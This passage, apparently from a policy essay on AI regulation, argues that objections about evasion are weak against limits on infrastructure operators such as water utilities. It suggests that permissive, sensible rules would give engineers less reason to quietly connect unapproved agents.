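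These precedents suggest that the objection is strong against bans on developing or publishing models, but weak against limits on infrastructure operators. A criminal can move to a private computer, and a developer may be able to move abroad, but a water company can't move its reservoirs. At a utility, evasion is more likely to come from an engineer who finds the approved agent too slow and quietly connects another one. A rule that allows useful work with sensible permissions would give the engineer less reason to do so.
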